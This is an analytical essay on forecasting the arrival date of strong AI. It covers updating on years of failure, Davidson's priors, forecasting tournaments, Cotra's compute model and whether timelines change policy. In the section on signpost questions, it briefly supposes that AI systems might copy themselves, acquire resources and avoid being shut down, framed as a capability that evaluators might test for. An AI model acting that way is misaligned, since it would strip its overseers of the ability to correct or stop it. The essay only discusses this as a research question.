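If strong AI doesn't arrive, nobody in this table should change their mind much before 2050. The person with the bell curve then loses nearly all confidence over the next twenty years, because almost all of their probability was on those years. The absence of strong AI counts as evidence from the beginning, but only as much as the person expected strong AI by then. On many sensible views, the probability of strong AI by 2026 was very low.

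### Learning from failure

In these examples, the passing years rule out dates but give no information about how hard the problem is. But a long run of failure is also some evidence that strong AI is harder to build than people thought. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Tom Davidson worked out how much this evidence should change a forecast. He was forecasting AGI, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard each year only how much research was going on and that AGI had not yet arrived.

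Laplace's rule of succession is a natural starting point. After *n* trials with *s* successes, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). But if each year of research is a trial, the rule gives absurd results. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that, under the rule, the founders of the field should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years.

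Davidson keeps the structure of the rule but chooses a more sensible starting point. He sets a chance *p* for the first year and a number *v* of "virtual successes", which controls how firmly to hold on to *p*. After *n* years of failure,

chance of AGI next year = *v* / (*v*/*p* + *n*).

He bases *p* on how often comparable things have happened. He gives most weight to ambitious but feasible goals that a serious scientific field is pursuing. He gives less to technologies that transformed work and society, of which he counts only two good examples, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and the least to famous mathematical conjectures. This leads him to a central estimate of 4% by 2036 and 18% by 2100.

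With one virtual success, a first-year chance of about 1 in 300 reproduces both figures. (Epoch AI gives his first-year chance as 4%, which seems to be a mistake, because it would imply about 15% by 2036.) By the start of 2021, 64 years of failure had lowered the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Extending the same calculation to the end of 2026 lowers the estimate for 2100 from 18% to about 17%.

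Davidson then allowed for the growth of the field. The number of AI researchers was rising by about 11% a year, compared with a typical 4%, and the computing power they used was rising faster still. So in some versions of the model, he counted each 1% increase in accumulated research, or in the computing power used for the largest AI system, as a trial. After averaging the versions and allowing for some chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100. This was the low estimate that Karnofsky weighed against much higher ones.

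Davidson found that the failure to build AGI by 2020 tends to keep the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 below 15%, but can't justify an estimate below 5%. Anyone with a lower estimate must have thought AGI extremely difficult from the start, or be relying on evidence about AI systems themselves. His method deliberately excludes that evidence, so it can't show whether recent progress should have raised the estimate. It does show that seventy years of failed attempts are weaker evidence against AGI by 2036 than they seem.

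The same formula changes little for the person from 2010. If they were unsure of the hazard rate and gave their view the weight of one virtual success, their 50% should have fallen to 41% by the end of 2026, instead of 43%. To stay at 50%, they would then have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

### Two kinds of 50%

Resilience is how little we expect new evidence to change a credence, and two credences with the same number can differ in it. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times and found it fair has a resilient 50% credence that the next toss will land heads. Suppose the same person presses a button on a machine that will show either a red or a green light. If they have no idea how the machine works, their credence in red is also 50%, but it is much less resilient.

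If the coin lands heads ten times in a row, an observer should still put the chance of heads on the next toss at about 50%. If the machine shows red ten times in a row, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another red at 11/12, or 92%. In Davidson's model, the estimate changes less in response to new evidence when more virtual successes are assumed. Epoch AI gives the example of a first-year chance of 1 in 100, followed by 100 years of failure. With one virtual success, the chance halves to 1 in 200, but with ten it falls only to 1 in 110.

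A 50% credence in strong AI by 2100 looks much more like the credence in the machine than the one in the coin, because nobody has watched thousands of civilisations try to build strong AI. But staying at 50% for years can make it look as resilient as the credence in the coin. The person would also say 50% about the machine for sixteen years if nobody pressed the button in that time.

### How much movement to expect

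*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) offers a way to check whether someone changes their mind too much without knowing what evidence they saw. It measures the movement of a credence *π* by summing the squares of its changes, and uncertainty by *π*(1 − *π*), which is 0.25 when *π* is one half and zero when *π* is 0 or 1. The paper proves that a rational person's expected movement equals the expected fall in their uncertainty.

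Suppose someone starts at 50% and hears two independent reports, each right three quarters of the time. The first report moves them to 75% or 25%. The second moves them to 90% or 10% if it agrees with the first, and back to 50% if it doesn't.

| Reports | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 5/8 | 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.085 | 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 |
| Disagree | 3/8 | 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 | 0 |
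| Average | | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two columns differ in each row but have the same average.

Someone at 50% who will eventually learn the answer should therefore expect a total movement of 0.25. If they have stayed at exactly 50% since 2010, they should still expect all of that movement, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint's assumption.

The test is much better at detecting credences that move too much than ones that move too little. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that a rational person's credence has at most about a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times. But Augenblick and Rabin show that no single record of small movements can prove someone irrational. They imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe during a long campaign. If he never makes one, an observer's credence that he will win rises from 50% to certainty in steps so small that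 their squares add up to almost zero. The same thing happens while people wait for strong AI, except that the credence gradually falls.

The test also can't show whether the evidence justified a change from exactly 50%, because any change of *d* from there adds *d*² to the movement and subtracts *d*² from the uncertainty.

When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty warranted, which means the forecasters were changing their minds too much. This is some reassurance for a person who rarely changes their mind, but those events resolved within a few years, and nobody knows whether the result carries over to a question about 2100.

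### Why a number might not move

Perhaps the only evidence worth having was that years had passed without strong AI. That would explain an estimate that slipped from 50% to 45%, but not one that stayed at exactly 50%. However, few people track their credences to the nearest percentage point, and 45% is still "about half". Some people who think they never updated may have updated correctly and rounded the change away.

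A credence may stay put because the evidence for and against cancelled out. People often give this explanation, and they should be able to say how strong the evidence was on each side. Suppose someone thinks that progress since 2010 tripled the odds of strong AI by 2100. With the constant hazard rate, their odds should be 0.77 × 3, or 2.3, a credence of 70%. To return to 50%, they need contrary evidence strong enough to cut the odds by more than half, and they ought to be able to say what it was. Favourable and unfavourable evidence also seldom arrive at the same time, so a credence that reflects both should have moved in the meantime.

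It helps to ask for the chance by 2040 as well. Evidence can move probability from late in the century to early without changing the total, which is roughly what happened to the superforecasters' estimates between 2022 and 2026.

Inattention is harder to notice in yourself. Carlsmith gives an example from his own forecasts, though it concerns risk rather than dates. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of AI capable of causing one at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8%, so he was implying that if such systems did arrive, he would be about 92% sure that things would be fine. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He more than doubled his 5% estimate soon afterwards, and suspects that he had learned little in between and had earlier failed to use what he already knew.

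His remedy is to imagine the later evidence now. Suppose someone at 50% thinks there is a 30% chance of some striking advance by 2030, and that seeing it would take them to 80%. If they also say that they would stay at 50% without it, their credence today should be

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59.

They should either move to 59% now or admit that the lack of an advance would lower their estimate, to about 37%.

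Anchoring means staying too close to a number because it was the starting point. The simplest check is to produce the estimate again by another route, for example by choosing a hazard rate for each decade and calculating the total probability. If the result is far from 50%, the forecaster was probably anchored to the old number. An even quicker test works for people who say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know, as some of the students did. It is to ask them for the chance by 2050 and the chance by 2200. If they say fifty-fifty for those dates too, they never had an estimate to update.

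*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Someone who ignores the weekly news about AI may be avoiding the first error. If their credence also stayed put through the few developments that really surprised them, they are more likely to be making the second.

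### What sixteen still years predict

The complaint has some merit. A person who has heard the arguments for 16 years without changing their mind has some reason to think that next year's arguments won't change it either. After 16 years without a substantial revision, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 18 chance of one in the next year, and a 37% chance of at least one in the next ten. This is a rather crude use of the rule, and Davidson warns against relying on it when there is other information. But even by this estimate, the chance of a revision within a decade is far from remote.

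A credence can stay at 50% for years for several reasons, so we can't conclude from the number alone that further discussion is useless. If the person overlooked existing evidence, or was anchored to their earlier estimate, a good conversation could change their credence in an afternoon. If they saw evidence on both sides and it cancelled out, the next result could change it. If there was no evidence, going over the same ground again is probably a waste of time until something new happens.

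Augenblick and Rabin's result also cannot show that discussion is useful. It implies that a person at 50% should expect to change their mind a good deal by the time the question is settled, but all of that change could come on the day strong AI arrives, when it would be too late to plan for it.

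## Can research and debate make the estimate better?

Nobody can yet score a forecast that gives strong AI a 50% chance by 2100, so evidence on whether people can make such forecasts well has to come from similar cases: old predictions of AI whose dates have passed, predictions about a narrower machine, political forecasts over 25 years, and short-term forecasts about AI. Most of this evidence is thin, but some of it is more favorable to forecasters than people tend to think.

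### Predictions since 1950

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the study people usually cite against AI forecasters. It drew on a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, of which 95 gave some sort of date for AI of roughly human ability. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction gave a range, or the year it gave a 50% chance.

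The study tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that they expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death, so this joke seems unfair. The second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, held up better. Of 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that current predictions probably repeated the errors of the failed ones.

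Neither conclusion holds up. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the dataset had no column for experts. The column that the study seems to have used recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", which could mean an expert's unexplained intuition or a layperson's trust in experts. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

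| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a good deal after all, but that doesn't show that any of them is accurate. Most of these predictions were still unresolved, and the selection effect that affected the conference surveys may explain why AGI researchers gave such early dates.

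The comparison with failed predictions has a subtler fault, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with an invented example. In 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all the predictions from 1980 have failed, along with two thirds of those from 1990 and one third of those from 2000. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions were. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timescales than the rest even if forecasters' habits never changed, so if the two sets look alike, those habits must have changed.

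A direct comparison finds that predictions of strong AI from before and after 2000 are very similar. If the chance that strong AI arrives in the next year stays constant until it does, the expected wait stays constant too. It can therefore be reasonable, at least for a while, to keep predicting that strong AI is twenty years away, so the similarity alone doesn't show that forecasters ignored the evidence.

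An early survey also did fairly well. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie asked 63 computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence, and the most common answer was more than 50 years. MIRI counts this as a success, but it was an easy one, since "more than 50 years" covers both 60 years and 6,000, and Michie apparently offered no choices between 20 and 50. Still, these researchers were less optimistic than the few people whose public predictions survive from that period. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* finds the same gap more generally, with public statements giving earlier dates than surveys of similar people. AI Impacts guesses that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but could still be fairly informative. It is hard to draw a stronger conclusion from 95 predictions, most of them unresolved.

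The most useful argument in Armstrong and Sotala's paper doesn't depend on the database. They distinguish "grind", progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from insight. Managers can often estimate how long a known kind of work will take, at least when other people are doing it, but it is much harder to predict when an insight will come. MIRI tells a story about the mathematician David Hilbert, who is supposed to have said in the early 1920s that all of his audience would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see a proof that √2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental. He had the order backwards. The transcendence proof came within a few years, Fermat's theorem took until 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

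### When would a computer beat the chess champion?

People who prefer extrapolating trends to asking experts often cite chess. In 1989, David Levy asked 43 participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would defeat the human world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. One participant had named that year, 13 had named earlier years, 28 had named later ones (11 of them 2010 or beyond), and one had said never. Programs had been improving steadily for two decades, and MIRI reports that Kurzweil predicted the year almost exactly by extending the trend. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in a research agenda also called *Forecasting AI Progress*, credit the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig with a correct extrapolation too, though they made it in 1995, only two years before the match.

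The experts' record looks less bad in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion that quotes Levy's book. The median answer was about 2000, three years too late. In 1986, Levy had extrapolated from the ratings of past programs and predicted that programs would reach champion level in 1994, three years too early. His forecast was good for one made 11 years ahead, but the median answer was no further off.

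Individual experts did worse, including some who knew the most. Levy didn't trust his own trend line and guessed 2014. Robert Hyatt, who wrote a leading chess program, had said 2000 in the poll, but his forecast got worse as he learned more about the problem. In 1993 he changed it to between 2010 and 2020, because he had spent years trying to make his program judge isolated passed pawns, which win some games and lose others. The difficulty was real, but a faster machine could win without solving it. Hyatt had considered this and doubted that search alone would be enough to beat Kasparov.

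Someone forecasting strong AI can take a warning from Hyatt, but can't easily copy Levy's method. Levy (1997) compared the old guesses with two trends, one in positions examined per second and the other in playing strength per year. Chess ratings put programs and people on one scale, and the champion's rating was the target. Nobody has a scale on which a known score would mean strong AI. Even in chess, it was slightly unclear whether the target had been reached. After Deep Blue's victory, Levy would say only that it belonged among the world's top four players.

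### Twenty-five years ahead

Few long-range forecasts can be scored. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of old ones and found it hard to learn from the results, partly because so many of the forecasts were too vague to judge.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) used better data. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. All the outcomes were known by 2022.

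The study scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, people who had worked on the subject averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. On borders, the two groups did about the same, with specialists averaging 0.097 and the others 0.092.

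*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by the same researchers, measured how well people separated the countries that changed from those that didn't. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen country that changed had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 0.98 | 0.97 |
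| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

The nuclear experts forecast almost as well 25 years ahead as five. Tetlock and colleagues favor an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who thinks expertise helps where causes are regular but not obvious. A country needs the technical means to build a bomb and a reason to want one, and an expert can check for both. Borders change for too many different reasons for an expert to do the same.

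This evidence is encouraging but limited. Only 4 of the 1988 forecasters and 11 of the 1997 ones were nuclear experts, they answered quickly, and the scale was so coarse that 65% of all the answers were zero. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The experts' average 25-year forecast for Iran was 52%, so the scores would have changed if Iran had become a nuclear power, and the experts would have lost their advantage if a chain of other countries had followed.

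The task also differs from predicting when strong AI will arrive. The experts had about twenty candidates to sort, and they could do well by seeing that Pakistan was more likely than Sweden to get nuclear weapons. Strong AI will arrive for the first time only once, and forecasters need to be able to tell 2040 from 2080. So the study is good evidence against the claim that nobody can see 25 years ahead, but very weak evidence that AI researchers can. Strong AI may resemble the nuclear case if it needs mostly chips, data and money, but borders are probably the better comparison if it needs several unknown ideas.

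### How the short-term AI forecasts turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, whose long-range dates came up earlier, also asked for short-term forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well over those 38 questions. On AI, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

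| AI result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Longterm Wiki gives the averages as 9.7% and 24.6%.

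To estimate how much more we should now trust the experts about AI, we can divide their probability by the superforecasters' on each of the four questions and multiply the ratios, which gives about 65. If the questions were independent, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts by 65 to 1. But the questions are far from independent, because the same advances in language models raised all four results. Treating the four as a single result of average strength gives a ratio of a little under 3. A fair ratio lies between these two, probably nearer the lower one.

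That is a reason to trust the experts more about next year's test scores, but a weaker reason to trust their dates for strong AI. Someone can predict test scores well and still misjudge how far a system that passes exams is from one that can do nearly any intellectual job. The institute found no clear link between people's short-term accuracy and their views about long-term risk.

The underestimates have continued. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its newer panel was substantially underestimating progress. Sometimes a surprising result means only that the test was easier than it looked, and the forecast date for strong AI needn't change. But a forecaster who is surprised in the same direction year after year should either change the date or say which results would change it.

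### Four months of argument

The tournament's organisers also wanted to know whether people could persuade each other. The 169 participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and saw other people's. The organisers gave prizes for accuracy and for reasons that helped others. For questions that nobody could score for decades, they rewarded people for predicting what other careful forecasters would say.

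Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of debate, neither specialists nor superforecasters had materially changed the other's views. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

Discussion changed how much forecasters within each group disagreed. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates for an advanced AI system fell by 38% during the tournament, while that of the AI specialists rose by 35%. There were only nine specialists, so one or two people could have caused the rise. The superforecasters' growing agreement doesn't show that they became more accurate, since it came on the subject where their short-term forecasts later did worse.

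Karger and colleagues say the stalemate would be puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners. An informed person's disagreement is evidence, so both sides should adjust their estimates. The researchers suggest that people looked for support for what they already thought, which is easier when the outcome that could prove them wrong is decades away. A more charitable possibility is that most participants had heard the main arguments and taken them into account before they arrived.

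Some of the disagreement may also have been noise. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The second number should be at least as high as the first, because the longer period includes the shorter one. The medians could only be inconsistent if at least some people had contradicted themselves. About 26% of superforecasters also thought AGI by 2070 was at least as likely as not, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, by 2072. The two extra years can't explain much of that gap. After four months, many of these people apparently still had no settled estimate.

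### A smaller group, for longer

In 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The project brought together 22 people for about two months. Half were experts worried about AI, and half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters.

The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group moved much more in absolute terms, but a gap of about 20 percentage points remained.

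The participants disagreed about the more distant future and about which side had to prove its case. The sceptics started from the fact that catastrophes of this size are extremely rare, while the worried group started from the idea that people were about to create something more capable than themselves. The two groups didn't differ enormously about the next few years, and they could explain each other's arguments, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

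Most of the gap between the two groups disappeared when the question changed. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about how soon and how severely things would go wrong. That was worth finding out, even though hardly anyone changed their answer to the original question.

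An exchange from November 2023 suggests that dates aren't much easier to agree on than risk, which was the subject of the collaboration. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, compared their forecasts of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40, and their estimates remained far apart after a long discussion.

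The forecasters learned more about why they disagreed. They discussed whether skills an AI system learns in one setting carry over to very different ones, how much AI would speed up AI research, and how many years to add to a forecast because projects usually take longer than expected. A reader who knew only their three median forecasts would learn from this discussion what to watch.

Waiting to see whether a forecast comes true is a slow way to test it. Kokotajlo's median implied a 50% chance of strong AI by late 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, someone who thought it impossible in that time will have given that outcome twice the probability Kokotajlo did. A likelihood ratio of two is useful evidence, but it isn't enough to settle the disagreement.

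### Using the brain as a yardstick

Cotra had already produced one of the most detailed models of the date in a 2020 report, the source of Karnofsky's figure of about 80% by 2100 for training a brain-sized model. The report estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, using several comparisons with biology. The smallest is the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, and the largest is all the computation that nervous systems did during evolution. The report then estimates when someone could afford each amount, given the price of hardware, the growth of spending and improvements in algorithms.

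In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that dates obtained this way are worthless. His main example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec worked out when supercomputers would match that speed and concluded that strong AI would come around 2010. By Yudkowsky's account, supercomputers reached that speed almost on schedule without bringing about strong AI.

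He thinks the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power people have
- how much they know about building minds
- how much computing power a mind requires, given that knowledge

Moravec had a graph for the first and almost nothing for the other two. Ignorance about either is enough to ruin the forecast, however good the graph. We can't get the missing number from the brain, because the resources evolution used have no known relation to the resources an engineer would need. Neurons are slow and biology is wasteful, so an engineer who understood minds well could manage with much less computation than a brain uses, though one who understood them badly might need far more.

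Moravec could have said that such errors don't matter much when hardware improves exponentially. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold mistake about the requirement moves the date by only five years. That works for small mistakes. But Cotra's smallest and largest comparisons differ by about 17 factors of ten, which at the same rate is some 85 years. Her report dealt with this by spreading probability across the whole range. Yudkowsky's objection is that averaging several irrelevant numbers doesn't produce a relevant one. (He wasn't arguing for a later date. He suspected that her median of about 2050 was too late.)

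Karnofsky replied that he used the report as a rough bound, not to pick out a year, as Yudkowsky's criticism assumed. He argued that if people will probably be able to afford even very large amounts of computation this century, it is hard to insist that transformative AI this century is unlikely.

Both seem largely right, but about different uses. Moravec's failure is a good reason to ignore a biological argument for 2035 over 2045. It is a weaker objection to a claim about the whole century, which could still hold if the estimate were wrong by several factors of ten. But even the bound assumes that researchers with enough computing power would find a method that uses it. Someone who thinks strong AI requires a new insight can accept all of Cotra's hardware estimates and still keep their probability at 50% or lower.

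### What people get from a debate without agreement

Defenders of these debates can answer that agreement is the wrong thing to measure. Two people may keep their original dates but learn which of their assumptions differ and which facts would change their minds. The tournament's researchers demonstrated this by putting some of the superforecasters' estimates into Cotra's model while keeping her estimates of the required computation.

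| Chance that someone can afford the computation by | Cotra's inputs (2020) | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% |

Substituting the superforecasters' estimates for Cotra's on matters such as hardware and spending moved the model's median from around 2050 to around 2080. People can check estimates of this kind within a few years.

The same exercise shows that they disagreed about much else. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives about 35% by 2070. When the researchers asked the superforecasters directly for the chance of transformative AI by that year, their median was 3.8%. Part of the gap comes from the definition, since the direct question required economic growth above 15% in a single year. The rest must come from doubts about the model itself, which more debate about chip prices would not have resolved.

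A written model also makes it easier to use new information. Suppose a forecaster thinks strong AI needs a million times more effective computation than people have now, and that effective computation grows tenfold every three years. The model puts strong AI 18 years away. If new data show tenfold growth every two years, the estimate falls to 12 years. Someone who only has a feeling that strong AI is 18 years away may not know how much to change their estimate after seeing the same data. Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022, and could say which inputs had changed.

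A model can encourage people to follow only the numbers it contains. Researchers could have added every new supercomputer to Moravec's graph without learning whether it left out other causes of progress in AI. Quick revision helps if the model includes roughly the right causes, and debate is one of the few ways to discover that it doesn't.

### Questions with earlier answers

If two people disagree about a forecast for 2060, they can look for an event before 2030 whose outcome would change at least one of their minds. Tetlock calls such events signposts. Good signposts are hard to choose because the most dramatic events often make poor forecasting questions.

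Let *q* be the chance that the answer turns out to be yes, *a* the long-term estimate after a yes, and *b* the estimate after a no. The estimate today must be *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, and the average squared change in it will be

*q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)².

Someone whose estimate is 50% might think there is a 2% chance of a breakthrough next year that would raise it to 95%. If the breakthrough doesn't happen, their estimate will fall only to about 49%. The average squared change is about 0.004. A less dramatic question might have a 40% chance of a yes, which would raise the estimate to 65%, while a no would lower it to 40%. Its average squared change is 0.015, more than three times as large. They will probably learn almost nothing by waiting for the breakthrough, even though it would be the more exciting result.

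A question that settles a disagreement has to do something further, which is to bring the two people closer. This invented example does so whichever way it comes out:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of strong AI by 2060, now | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 50% | 10% |
| Estimate after yes | 75% | 38% |
| Estimate after no | 45% | 18% |

The gap between the two people's estimates is 40 points now, and it would shrink to 37 after a yes or 27 after a no. A no narrows it more because the first person, who had half expected a yes, would lower their estimate by 15 points, while the second would lower theirs by only 2. The question helps only if the two people expect different answers and both think the answer matters. Many supposed tests fail the second requirement. For example, one person may regard a new benchmark as a step towards strong AI, while the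 other thinks it tests memory and would not change their estimate even after a perfect score.

The 22 people in the adversarial collaboration searched for questions of this kind about AI risk. One of the best was whether, by 2030, an independent testing group such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups by about one percentage point out of twenty. That is a small change given how much work went into finding the question. It fits their finding that they disagreed mostly about later decades.

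Questions about dates may do better, because the causes of an early arrival should produce more evidence in the near term. The obvious candidates are the issues Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed, such as whether a system can learn an unfamiliar kind of work as quickly as a person, or how much faster AI research goes when AI does part of it. Someone still has to turn these into questions with clear answers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked specialists what research on AI forecasting should focus on, and the highest priorities included the quality of measures of progress and ways to check long-term forecasts that have only partly come due.

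People also tend to reinterpret a result once they know it. Tetlock and colleagues therefore propose that rival camps write down beforehand how much each will change its estimate after each possible answer, and that someone keep a public record of whether they do. Either person in the table could still decide later that the question was a bad one, but with "75% after yes, 45% after no" on record, it would at least be obvious that they had changed the terms.

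## Would a different date change what anyone should do?

Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, wrote in a 2022 post that within a reasonable range of dates for AGI, the right actions are mostly the same. He agreed that the date matters at the extremes, since people with one year to prepare should do different things from people with a hundred. Others have defended versions of this view, usually with one kind of decision in mind, such as which research project to choose or what to ask a government for. Much of the disagreement arises because people apply a claim about one kind of decision to another.

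### Good at any date, or best at any date

Brundage listed things people should do as quickly as possible, regardless of the date:

- improve the norms about which AI research to publish
- assess and manage the risks of AI systems more rigorously
- get the organisations that build powerful AI to talk to one another about safety
- bring competent, well-meaning people into companies and governments
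- start serious regulation
- do basic research on safety and policy

Many of these actions are worth taking for more than one reason. A company that assesses its current systems carefully prevents some harm now, and its staff get practice for the next system.

Brundage also doubted that advance notice is as useful as people imagine. Between 2020 and 2022 he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images, because they knew what OpenAI and others were working on. They were right, but it didn't help them prepare much. People still had to study each system once it existed, coordinate with other organisations, and win over those who had ignored the forecasts, and nobody could have guessed some of the risks beforehand. Brundage connected this to a dilemma about controlling technology that David Collingridge made famous. People tend to intervene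 either before they know enough or after change has become hard. Collingridge's answer was to act in steps that can later be undone.

If a confident two-year forecast helped so little, a vague one about 2060 will hardly help anyone prepare for a particular system. But people use long-range dates for other decisions, such as what to study, and Brundage's experience is weaker evidence about those.

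Several people who commented on the post thought he had shown too little, because an action worth doing at every plausible date may not always be the best use of someone's time. One pointed out that persuading smart people to work on AI safety also means persuading them not to work on something else. Another had conversations about careers or recruitment about once a week in which the answer depended on timelines. If strong AI will arrive early, it is better to look for people who can soon do technical safety research. Building up expertise in policy is better for a middling date, and spreading a general concern for the future is better for a late one. People in policy also tend to have most of their influence late in their careers, so those careers look worse if there is little time.

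This seems right. Brundage's list is a useful guide to what will probably do some good, but it doesn't show how to divide time among the items.

Some of the comments also unintentionally support Brundage. One person doubted that regulation would help and guessed that most efforts to place well-intentioned people at AI companies had done more harm than good, because nobody yet knew how to make AGI safe. Another expected regulation to go wrong, as they thought it usually does. Both disagreed with Brundage about what to do, but their reasons had little to do with the date, so agreeing on one wouldn't have brought them much closer to him.

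### Urgency

Brundage's other main argument was that forecasts had already made AGI this century seem plausible and had little left to achieve. By 2022 there were credible surveys, government reports that mentioned AGI without dismissing it, and a book by Stuart Russell that took it seriously. More work of this kind was unlikely to persuade anyone who still disagreed, and governments can make policy without a consensus.

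He later changed his mind about this. Brundage, in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, explained in October 2024 that most policymakers won't act unless a problem seems urgent to them. If it is urgent, somebody has to show them credibly why. His example was COVID, which followed many warnings that countries should prepare for a pandemic. He was giving up the idea that forecasts had little left to achieve, but he gave no sign of thinking that the right policies depend closely on the date. (A partial copy of Brundage's 2022 post on the forum LessWrong has a note disowning it. The note is missing from his own page and seems to come from whoever made the copy.)

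Two months later, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and Brundage wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI would almost certainly be better than humans in nearly every cognitive domain within a few years. He told people who could improve AI governance to do so immediately or in the next few months, and not to plan for influence several years away.

Most of what he asked for was already on the 2022 list: regulation, more expertise in government, better safety practices at companies and more dialogue. But the deadline and the priorities had changed. He now put security first, because nobody can govern a system that others can steal. He also thought there was no time for thousands more papers about the immediate steps, and wanted fundamental policy research only for the period after superhuman systems exist. So a near date at least partly removed one item, basic policy research, from a list that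 was supposed to suit any date.

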